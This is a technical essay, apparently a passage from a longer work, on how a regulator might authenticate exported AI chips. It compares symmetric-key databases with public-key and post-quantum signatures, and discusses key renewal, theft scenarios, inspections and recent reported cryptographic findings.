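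If a company can renew a key, it has to decide how often. Van Dijk and colleagues, three of whom worked at RSA's laboratory, modelled this problem as a game called FlipIt, in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a secret. The attacker takes control by stealing the current key, and the defender regains control by renewing it. Each move carries a penalty, and neither player can see when the other has moved.

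Suppose the defender renews the key d times a year and the attacker steals it a times a year, both at regular intervals, with the attacker starting at a random moment. Suppose also that the defender renews the key at least as often as the attacker steals it, so that a ≤ d. The share of time that the attacker controls the key can then be derived in three steps.

1. The defender's renewals are 1/d years apart and the thefts are 1/a years apart. Since 1/a is at least as long as 1/d, at most one theft falls between two renewals. The probability that one does is (1/d) / (1/a) = a/d.
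2. The theft is equally likely to come at any point between the two renewals, so on average the attacker keeps control for half of that time.
3. The attacker's share is therefore (a/d) × (1/2) = a/(2d).

If an attacker steals the key once a year and the defender renews it once a year, the attacker has control half of the time. Monthly renewal cuts this to about 15 days a year, and daily renewal to half a day a year.

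Frequent renewal can also make theft unprofitable. Suppose each theft costs the attacker as much as a month of control is worth. If the defender renews the key more often than every two months, a theft gives the attacker less than a month of control on average, so a rational attacker gives up. Renewal costs the defender money too, and posting a new token every two months would cost far more than changing a key remotely. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise designers to make renewal cheap.

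Regular renewal works badly against an attacker who can find out when it happens, because the attacker can steal each new key immediately and have control nearly all the time. Renewing at random intervals addresses this. The formula also assumes that renewal shuts the attacker out. An attacker is not shut out if the new key is just a hash of the old one, or if new keys are issued while the intruder is still in the database, as might have happened at SK Telecom. The formula also leaves out the value of old recordings.

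If the defender moves less often than the attacker, the same reasoning with the roles reversed gives the attacker a share of 1 − d/(2a). For a SecurID token that its owner replaces every four years, d = 1/4, so with one theft a year the attacker would control the seed 87.5 percent of the time. If the defender never renews the key, d is zero and the attacker's long-run share is 100 percent, because the key stays compromised after the first theft.

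## A regulator's database of AI-chip secrets

As of early December 2026, a regulator's database of AI-chip secrets is hypothetical, because none of the main proposals for checking AI chips would have a regulator hold a symmetric secret for every chip. But the US Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. If a regulator used symmetric keys for these checks, or for the usage reports and licences that researchers have proposed, anyone who copied its key database could deceive the regulator.

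### What the current proposals require

The Chip Security Act is the closest to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the measures will probably become law, but they had not by 4 December.

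One version of the text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre chips. The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and make companies supply the information for it, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". The text never mentions keys, and a record of locations and users doesn't need them, though an official might argue that the quoted phrase covers a chip's secret key. It also does not direct the department to require a kill switch or changes to hardware.

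The best-developed technical option is a ping, a signal whose travel time sets a maximum distance to the chip. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. A third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, would run the servers. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also expects companies rather than the government to run the checks.

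These systems would generally use public-key signatures. In *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location checks, each chip signs the challenge with its own private key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would put a separate security processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that wipes the private key if anyone tampers with it.

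Licensing proposals go further. Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed such on-chip controls in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a chip that slows down or stops unless a regulator regularly renews its licence. The chip checks each licence with a public key built into its circuits. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, originally wanted US rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

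These proposals give a regulator only one central database, a register of chip owners and locations, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers feasible in less than a year. The register is sensitive, but a thief couldn't use it to impersonate a chip.

### How large the file would be

Suppose a regulator nevertheless kept a 32-byte secret for each of ten million chips. The file would take up

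10,000,000 × 32 bytes = 320 megabytes.

The real number of chips is probably higher. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company expected to ship 20 million GPUs of its two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, by the end of 2026. Nvidia was counting two GPUs per package, which makes about 10 million packages. It had also shipped about 4 million GPUs of the older Hopper generation. If Nvidia has met its forecast, the total is around 14 million chips, and their secrets would take up 448 megabytes, which still fits on a CD.

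Chips from Google, Amazon and Chinese companies would add millions more. Even with 30 million chips, the file would be smaller than a gigabyte. An American regulator's file might be much smaller, because the Chip Security Act would not apply to chips inside the United States.

### Forged location answers

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted "landmark server" at a known location could check a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the server and the chip shared a symmetric key K, the server would send the chip a random challenge r, check its answer MAC(K, r) and measure the response time t.

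No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives t milliseconds after the request was sent, whoever answered was at most 300 × t / 2 kilometres away. For a reply that takes 4 milliseconds, the limit is 600 kilometres.

Suppose a smuggler moves the chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. The smuggler could leave a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward each challenge to the chip and send back its answer. But light needs about 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so the answer would arrive too late.

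A smuggler who has the key K doesn't need to forward the challenge r to the chip. The computer in Kuala Lumpur calculates MAC(K, r) itself and answers within 4 milliseconds, while the chip trains models in Shenzhen. The ping therefore measures only the distance to the nearest copy of the key.

Smugglers could also try to extract the key from the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may be able to do this, but a smuggler would have to repeat the attack on every chip.

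### Forged reports of use

A regulator might also want to know what a chip has been doing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could verify the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs over a given period. The chip would send this number in a report, along with MAC(K, r ‖ report), where r is again a new challenge. An owner who has K can block the chip's real report and send a false one with a valid MAC.

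The secrets of 8,000 chips would be enough to hide a large training run. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips would perform

8,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

This is more than twice the 10^25 operations above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. The owner could report that all the chips were idle.

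Running 8,000 H100s at full power takes 5.6 megawatts before cooling, so a regulator that compared the owner's reports with electricity records could catch a crude lie about whether the chips were running. It would have more trouble catching an owner who admitted that the chips were busy but misreported what they were used for.

A foreign intelligence agency could instead use the keys to send forged reports that made a law-abiding company look guilty. If the real report also arrived, the regulator would know that something was wrong but not which report was genuine, and the company could accuse the regulator of forging the incriminating one.

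### Forged licences and commands

A theft would do the most damage if chips used the same K to check that messages come from the regulator. A thief could renew the licences of smuggled chips indefinitely. A hostile state could shut down other people's chips, if it could get messages to them through their owners' networks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that mandatory location checks would create new weaknesses in American chips. That objection would be much stronger against a system in which one stolen file gave control over millions of chips.

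Separate keys would limit this damage. Each chip could hold two independent random secrets, R for its reports and C for the regulator's commands:

report: MAC(R, r ‖ report)

command: MAC(C, n ‖ command)

Here n is a counter that increases with every command, so that nobody can replay an old one. The regulator needs R whenever a chip answers, so it must keep the R values on a system that is always running. It needs C only to issue a command. If licences lasted a year, 14 million chips would require about 38,000 renewals a day. An offline computer could calculate the renewal commands in seconds, and staff could transfer them on a disk.

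The keys have to be independent. If the regulator calculated both from one master key on the reporting server, an intruder there could calculate both too.

| Use of the secret | What a thief could do | Possible after stealing only the R values? |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Make a smuggled chip appear to be at its approved site | Yes |
| Reports of use | Hide a training run or incriminate an honest owner | Yes |
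| Licences and commands | License smuggled chips or shut down other people's | No |

If chips checked licences with a public key, the regulator would not need a database of C values, but losing its one private key would be as dangerous as losing every C value.

### How chips differ from tokens and SIM cards

Recovering from a theft would be easier with AI chips in some ways. People at 30,000 organisations carried RSA's tokens, and SK Telecom had to hand out SIM cards to 23 million subscribers. AI chips sit in data centres, often thousands at a time. If the average site held 10,000, all 14 million would be in 1,400 places. Unlike SecurID tokens, the chips are also connected to networks and run software their makers can update.

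It is less clear who owns the chips than this suggests. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after their first export. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act would allow, but not require, a record of this. A regulator can easily find a large cloud company's chips, but it most needs to find chips held by others.

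Replacing chips would also cost far more than replacing tokens. Gartner's analyst put the cost of replacing a SecurID token at $1.30. AI Frontiers cites a case in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia, or about $37,500 per chip, which is about 29,000 times as much.

| | SecurID token | SIM card | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number at risk | About 40 million | 26 million at SK Telecom | About 14 million from Nvidia |
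| Cost of replacing one | $1.30 | Perhaps €1 | About $37,500 |
| New secret without new hardware | Impossible | No standard procedure | Only if the designers allow for it |
| Effect of a theft on the device's owner | Harmful | Harmful | Possibly profitable |

A regulator might have to replace the chips, depending on how they store their secrets. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia fuses the H100's keys into the chip at the factory. Nobody can rewrite those fuses. A secret in a separate component on the circuit board would be much cheaper to replace, but a smuggler could leave that component at the approved site and take the chip, unless a tamper-detecting enclosure held the two together.

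Even a rewritable secret would be hard to renew remotely. 3GPP's Diffie-Hellman method for SIM cards locks out a thief who only eavesdrops, but a chip's owner can do more because they control its network cable. If the owner has the old K, a computer at the approved site can take the chip's place in the exchange and receive the new key, while the real chip in Shenzhen keeps the old one. A phone subscriber would soon notice such a swap because their phone would stop working, but the smuggler doesn't want the real chip to communicate with the regulator.

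To replace a stolen secret, the regulator would therefore need either an inspector with physical access to the chip or something in the chip that the stolen file did not contain, such as a private key.

### When the owner profits from the theft

Lockheed Martin noticed that attackers were using its employees' token codes, and it had good reason to tell RSA. A chip owner who buys stolen chip secrets would keep quiet. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that people who have chips may have a strong motive to falsify the chips' location. Sellers might not complain either. The CAIS Action Fund argues that "companies profit from every chip sold, regardless of where it ends up."

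The regulator would be unlikely to detect the fraud on its own. A mobile operator can spot a cloned SIM card because the real one also connects to the network, but a smuggler would make sure that only the copy of a chip responds to the regulator's checks. Honest owners' chips would still pass, as would the copies, so the regulator's records would show fewer missing chips than before the theft.

A smuggler also needs only a small fraction of the records. The secrets of 8,000 chips would make up 0.06 percent of a database of 14 million and take up 256 kilobytes, less than many email attachments. A limit on requests that would have caught the RSA theft would miss a theft this small. Insiders are therefore a bigger danger here than in the RSA case. An employee could quickly copy a short list of secrets, and a smuggler could offer a bribe of $1 million, which would be only 0.3 percent of the value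 of a $300 million shipment.

Keeping the secrets in an HSM that returns only yes or no would remove most of this opportunity. The regulator would still have to watch the people who handle backups and those at the factory, because each secret exists there before it reaches the HSM. It should also log which chip each lookup concerns, because an unexplained query about one smuggler's chips matters more than a day with many queries.

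### What a regulator could do after a theft

Suppose the regulator learns that someone has copied its database, but doesn't know who has the secrets or which ones they are using. RSA's customers were in this position in March 2011. The regulator has three options.

The regulator could stop trusting every affected chip. This is the only option that guarantees nobody can fool it with a stolen secret, but it also harms honest owners. If chips needed licences to run, 14 million of them might have to stop. At $37,500 each, they are worth $525 billion and lose about $360 million in value every day over a four-year working life. The regulator would be under enormous pressure not to do this, and owners would know that.

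The regulator could keep accepting the chips' answers but treat them as weaker evidence. Suppose smugglers have moved 100 of 10,000 chips and bought the secrets for 50 of those. The 9,900 chips that were not smuggled answer correctly, as do computers impersonating the 50 chips whose secrets were bought. The other 50 smuggled chips fail. The check now finds only half of the smuggled chips instead of all of them, even though just 50 of the 9,950 correct answers, or 0.5 percent, are false. The largest smugglers are also the most likely to have bought secrets.

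That may be acceptable for export controls. CSET values location checks mainly because they generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and a check that misses half of the smuggled chips can still do both. It would not be acceptable for a treaty in which states promised not to train very large models, because a state could break its promise with a single hidden data centre.

The third option is to send inspectors, who don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction p of a site's chips is missing and an inspector looks for n chips chosen at random from the register, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

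1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of a site's chips are missing, 299 random checks give a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If 5 percent are missing, 59 checks are enough. Checking 299 chips at each of 1,400 sites would take about 420,000 checks, covering 3 percent of all the chips.

Inspectors could not rely on a stolen secret to identify a chip, because someone could have copied the secret onto a cheap circuit board. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences, and their method identified up to 100 percent of GPUs correctly in small tests. The regulator would have to record these fingerprints before a theft. Inspections would also have to be unannounced. The Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that owners who know the date could move evidence beforehand. Even a good inspection shows only where a chip is that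 day, not what it computed earlier, and a hostile government could keep the inspectors out.

The sensible course is to combine the second and third options. The regulator would continue its checks but treat the results only as leads. It would inspect the largest sites and the least-known owners first, and give each chip a new secret during the visit if the chip's design allows. It would have to secure rights of access, hire inspectors and record fingerprints in advance.

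It would also have to tell the governments and companies that relied on its evidence, because otherwise they, like RSA's customers, would be unable to judge their own risk.

### How well governments protect such files

The best-known evidence is the theft from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. In 2015 OPM announced that intruders had taken the personnel records of 4.2 million people and the background investigation files of 21.5 million, which contained the intimate details that people disclose to get a security clearance. The intruders also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, which, like a secret in a chip's fuses, cannot be replaced.

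A House committee's 2016 investigation described a mistake much like one at RSA. OPM learned of an intruder in March 2014 and watched for two months before expelling the intruder in late May. Earlier in May, a second intruder had got in with a contractor's username and password. OPM missed the second intruder, who copied the background files that summer. It did not discover the theft until April 2015. A Department of Homeland Security official told Congress that encryption would not have helped, because the intruders had valid credentials.

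OPM's inspector general had criticised the agency's security for years, so it was far from the best a government can do. OPM's staff and contractors also had to read the stolen files, whereas nobody needs to read a chip's secret. The theft is therefore strong evidence against keeping chip secrets on an ordinary government server, but much weaker evidence against keeping them in an HSM.

A more recent case is closer to a chip regulator's position. In January 2024 intruders got into a system through which chemical plants had sent their security plans to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything, and said it had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruders' reach. It still warned the companies, because it could not rule out that someone had seen their files. Its precautions probably worked, but even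 the agency responsible for defending federal networks could not keep the intruders out.

Intelligence agencies protect secrets better than OPM did, but they are also vulnerable to insiders. Edward Snowden was an NSA contractor when he copied the documents about GCHQ's theft of SIM keys. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold the Soviet Union the keys to naval cipher machines from the late 1960s until 1985. Walker did it for money, so his case is more like that of an official whom a chip smuggler might bribe.

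### The case for a regulator's database

A chip regulator could protect its database more easily than RSA or SK Telecom could, because it would need only to confirm answers. One check a day on each of 14 million chips comes to

14,000,000 / 86,400 ≈ 162 checks a second,

which a small group of HSMs in one guarded room could handle without ever releasing a secret. The regulator would not need to send the secrets anywhere, so a spy would have no key files to intercept once the factory had delivered them. Two agencies could also each hold a separate secret for every chip.

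A theft from the regulator would do less lasting damage than a theft from a mobile operator. The secrets would authenticate chips but would not encrypt anyone's communications, so the thief could not use them to decrypt old recordings. Inspectors could still check the chips by other means, and checks that use the secrets would remain useful against smugglers who did not have them.

A regulator might also want evidence that doesn't depend on the chip maker. If Nvidia both issued the chips' keys and ran the checks, the regulator would be relying on a company with a commercial interest in the result. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) describes how the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed tracking "potentially infeasible", while Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had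 privately told him "of course we can do this". A foreign government would have even more reason to want its own secret in each chip.

Cost is a weaker reason to use symmetric keys in AI chips than in electricity meters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a circuit for checking public-key signatures that needs about 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion.

Keeping its own database would also not necessarily make the regulator independent of the chip maker. The chip maker's factory would normally write the secrets into the chips, and the regulator could not confirm that the factory had deleted its copies. To be independent, the regulator would need its own staff and equipment on the production line, which for most AI chips is in Taiwan.

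## Whether quantum-resistant signatures make a secret database unnecessary

The main remaining argument for a regulator's database of chip secrets is that a large quantum computer could break today's public-key signatures but not symmetric keys. This argument weakened in August 2024, when NIST published standards for quantum-resistant signatures. One of these standards relies only on hash functions, as HMAC does, and the verifier still stores only public keys.

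### What a quantum computer could break

Most signatures today use elliptic curves or the RSA algorithm. RSA is secure only if nobody can factor very large numbers, and elliptic-curve signatures are secure only if nobody can find a from g^a. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Anyone with such a computer could calculate a chip's private key from its public key, so a regulator's list of public keys would become as dangerous as a list of symmetric secrets.

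The best general quantum attack on a symmetric key is Grover's algorithm, which finds an n-bit key in about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n. For a 128-bit key at a billion steps a second, that takes

2^64 / 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds, or about 580 years.

The steps of a quantum key search have to run one after another, so 100 quantum computers would be only 10 times as fast as one. Finding a 256-bit key would take 2^128 steps, which is too many to be feasible.

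The threat from quantum computers is less urgent for device checks than for recorded phone calls, because a forged answer is useful only while the verifier still accepts that type of signature. A regulator could therefore use elliptic-curve signatures until shortly before someone broke them, if it knew when that would happen and the chips could switch to another type.

### How to sign with a hash function

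The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a simple hash-based signature in the 1970s.

1. The chip picks 256 pairs of random values and publishes the hashes of all 512.
2. To sign a message, the chip hashes it into 256 bits. For each bit it reveals one value from the corresponding pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.
3. The verifier hashes the 256 revealed values and compares the results with the published hashes.

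A forger would have to find a value that produces one of the published hashes, and a good hash function makes that infeasible even for a quantum computer.

Each signature reveals half of the private key, so the chip must not use the same key twice. After k signatures with one key, an attacker knows both values for most of the bits and only one value for about

256 / 2^(k−1)

of them. A forged message has to match the earlier messages only at those bits. After two signatures that is 128 bits, which is still too many. After four it is 32, and the attacker can find a suitable message by trying about four billion small variations.

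LMS and XMSS, which NIST approved in SP 800-208, join many one-time keys of a more compact kind into a tree. The signer hashes the public keys together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, which serves as the public key for the whole tree. But the signer has to keep a record of which one-time keys it has used, and this is risky when the signer is a chip in a smuggler's hands. By cutting the power at the right moment, the smuggler might make the chip lose its record of using a key, collect several signatures from that key and forge another. LMS and XMSS are better suited to a manufacturer that signs its firmware in a guarded room.

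SLH-DSA, the standard in FIPS 205, doesn't need to remember which keys it has used. The version with the shortest signatures has 2^63 keys at the bottom of its tree and picks one almost at random for each signature. Each key can safely sign a few messages, so occasionally reusing one does no harm.

### What the larger signatures cost

NIST's other new signature standard, ML-DSA, uses lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The table compares the smallest signatures of SLH-DSA and ML-DSA with the alternatives. The LMS row is for a tree with 32,768 one-time keys.

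| Method | Stored by the verifier for each chip | Size of one answer | Is the stored copy secret? | Designed to resist quantum computers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC with SHA-256 | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| Elliptic curve P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | No | No |
| LMS | 56 bytes | 1,612 bytes | No | Yes |
| ML-DSA | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | No | Yes |
| SLH-DSA | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | No | Yes |

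An SLH-DSA public key is no larger than a symmetric secret. A file for 14 million chips would be 448 megabytes with either, but the regulator could publish the file of public keys.

Each answer would be about 245 times as large. If every chip answered once a day, the regulator would receive

14,000,000 × 7,856 bytes ≈ 110 gigabytes a day.

That averages about 10 megabits a second, which a home broadband connection can handle.

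Computation is a bigger problem. An SLH-DSA signature of this size takes about 2.2 million hash calculations, compared with two for an HMAC. A small circuit that did a million a second would need more than two seconds to sign. Checking a signature takes only about 2,000 calculations, so one ordinary processor could check a signature from each of the 14 million chips every day.

The two seconds matter for location checks, which depend on a fast reply. A two-second reply shows only that the chip is within 300,000 kilometres, which includes everywhere on Earth. The chip can avoid this problem by signing after the timed part of the check, a variation on what cryptographers call distance bounding.

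1. The chip picks a random temporary secret s and sends the server its hash, H(s).
2. The server sends the challenge r and starts a clock. The chip immediately answers with MAC(s, r), and the server stops the clock when the answer arrives.
3. The chip signs s and r together, taking as long as it needs, and sends s and the signature.
4. The server checks that s matches the hash from step 1, then checks the MAC and the signature.

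A smuggler's computer near the server cannot answer in time because it doesn't have the secret s. It cannot substitute its own secret either, because the chip signs only values it generated itself and uses each for only one challenge. The check still uses a symmetric key, but this key lasts a few seconds and never enters a database.

### Lattices and the AI discoveries of late 2026

ML-DSA is much faster than SLH-DSA, and its signatures are less than a third the size. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) writes that ML-DSA is also the only general-purpose signature the NSA's current guidelines allow. But ML-DSA depends on newer, lattice-based mathematics, and AI systems have recently found new attacks on lattices.

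On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of structured lattice ML-DSA uses. The company said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two post-quantum standards, according to a Reuters report quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026).

The attack is nowhere near practical. Outside cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA. Older attacks need far less computation, but they are impractical too. The new method gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice grows, and ML-DSA keeps that dimension fixed at 256. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised users of ML-DSA to do nothing for now, although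 he thought cryptographers should reassess its strength. CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon and urged standards bodies to approve more signatures based on different mathematics.

This is a reason to prefer SLH-DSA to ML-DSA, but not to prefer symmetric keys. HMAC and SLH-DSA can both use the hash function SHA-256, so a regulator that trusts it in one has little reason to distrust it in the other. AI has also made progress against symmetric ciphers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES. That version had seven rounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, while the full cipher with a 128-bit key has ten.

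On 2 December the NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, partly because AI companies had disclosed discoveries about "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in those systems' underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. SLH-DSA is one of those standards, so the hash functions it shares with HMAC are presumably unaffected.

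The weakened algorithms probably include 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256. Valsorda inferred this from the NSA's list of algorithms for operators to look for, which includes those curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the NSA had recommended RSA and P-384 before anyone reported a new attack.

Google's response supports Valsorda. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that Chrome will soon reject P-256 keys used by companies that issue website certificates, but will still accept their 2,048-bit RSA keys. Cryptographers had considered P-256 stronger, so Google seems to know of a problem with it.

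It is less clear whether RSA is safe. Bellovin wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests AI has made no progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", as quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). He may have meant that everyone should replace both, which was already planned because of quantum computers.

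For a chip regulator, the discovery means that elliptic-curve signatures could fail before anyone builds a large quantum computer. New chips should therefore support a post-quantum signature from the start.

### Where symmetric keys still have an advantage

Quantum-resistant signatures are hardest to adopt on chips that already exist. The NSA warns that signature algorithms built into hardware may be impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the hardware. Garrett writes that most TPMs (the security chips in ordinary computers) more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. If an AI chip had a similar limit but could also compute a MAC, a symmetric key might be its only protection against quantum computers.

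This helps only if the chip and the regulator can securely establish a shared secret. If the factory kept no copy of a suitable secret, the chip has to send the regulator a new key and authenticate it with its old signature. A chip with updatable firmware could send an SLH-DSA public key the same way and compute SLH-DSA signatures in software, though slowly. In both cases, the chip has to send the new key before anyone can forge its old signature.

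The chip's firmware check may be a worse problem. If the chip relies on a breakable signature to verify new firmware, a forger could install firmware that reveals the chip's symmetric secret as well.

An attack on elliptic curves might also cost too much to be worth using. Garrett estimates that extracting a private key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars, so P-256 would still be good enough for TPMs if breaking a key cost more than that. Similarly, a smuggler would not pay more than $37,500 to forge the signature of an AI chip worth that much, unless a single expensive calculation helped to break many keys.

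Symmetric keys are easier to justify in very small devices, which have limits that AI chips don't have. An electricity meter or a battery-powered sensor may not have the energy for millions of hash calculations or the bandwidth for an eight-kilobyte answer. A SecurID token could not use SLH-DSA, because its user would have to type about 19,000 digits.

A regulator that distrusted every new signature scheme could require both an ML-DSA signature and a MAC in response to each challenge. A thief who copied the MAC secrets would still have to break ML-DSA. But requiring both an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature would offer similar protection without a secret database. CIRG recommends hybrids of this kind, which combine different mathematical foundations.

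### Thefts of private keys

In a public-key system, every device still holds a secret private key. In 2025 the research lab Security Explorations extracted one from an eSIM chip running software by Kigen, whose technology is in more than 2 billion SIMs. The lab's *eSIM security* describes how it installed a malicious app on the chip and read out the private key behind the chip's certificate. The certificate came from a scheme run by the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and was valid for 100 years.

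The theft revealed only one chip's private key, but operators worldwide trusted it. When a customer buys an eSIM, the operator encrypts the subscription data so that only a certified chip can read it. The researchers used the stolen key to decrypt this data on their own computer for subscriptions they had bought from AT&T, Vodafone, China Mobile and at least six other operators, and found secrets such as OPc. The researchers did not think the key would give them access to eSIMs that other people had already downloaded.

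Kigen fixed the software over the air. Its bulletin *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) emphasised that an attacker needed physical access to a chip and publicly known keys, and described the patch and safer test settings. But the patch only stops further extractions. To make a stolen key useless, someone has to revoke its certificate by adding it to a list of certificates that operators refuse. The bulletin did not discuss revocation.

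The Korean operator KT, which the country's privacy regulator fined in July 2026, made a more basic mistake. KT installs femtocells, small base stations that improve reception, in homes and offices. *Korea’s Largest Telco KT Fined $39m After Femtocell Campaign* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that hackers extracted the certificate from a lost femtocell and put it into one they had built. They got phones to connect to this device and intercepted payment codes, which they used to steal about 240 million won ($175,000).

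KT's femtocells all used the same certificate, which was valid for 10 years, according to a summary of the science ministry's interim findings by MLex (2025). A copy of the certificate from one lost device therefore worked as well as a copy of a whole key database, and KT could not revoke the certificate without disconnecting its genuine femtocells. The hackers had access from October 2024 to September 2025 and exposed the data of 16,647 subscribers, according to PIPC (2026). KT noticed only after customers complained about fraudulent payments.

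The most valuable private key in such a system is the one the manufacturer uses to certify each device's public key. A thief who has it can certify fake devices as genuine. Garrett illustrates the danger with the mishandled private key of eMudhra, a certificate company. But the manufacturer can keep its key offline in an HSM because it uses the key only when making devices, whereas a verifier needs its symmetric secrets every time a device answers.

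| What the thief has | What the thief can impersonate | What the verifier has to revoke |
|---|---|---|
| One device's own private key | That device | One certificate |
| A private key shared by all devices | Any of the devices | The certificate of every device |
| The manufacturer's signing key | Any number of invented devices | The manufacturer's certificate |
| A database of symmetric secrets | Every device in the database | Every secret |
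| A database of public keys | Nothing | Nothing |

A regulator can reduce the harm from a stolen signing key by keeping a register of each chip's public key, recorded when the factory makes the chip. It could then reject invented chips, which would not be on the register, and keep accepting genuine ones while the manufacturer replaced its signing key. Hurst points out that on the internet, every computer that still trusts an old certificate stays exposed until somebody updates it. But a chip regulator would run the only verifier, so it could stop trusting a stolen key on the day it learned of the theft.
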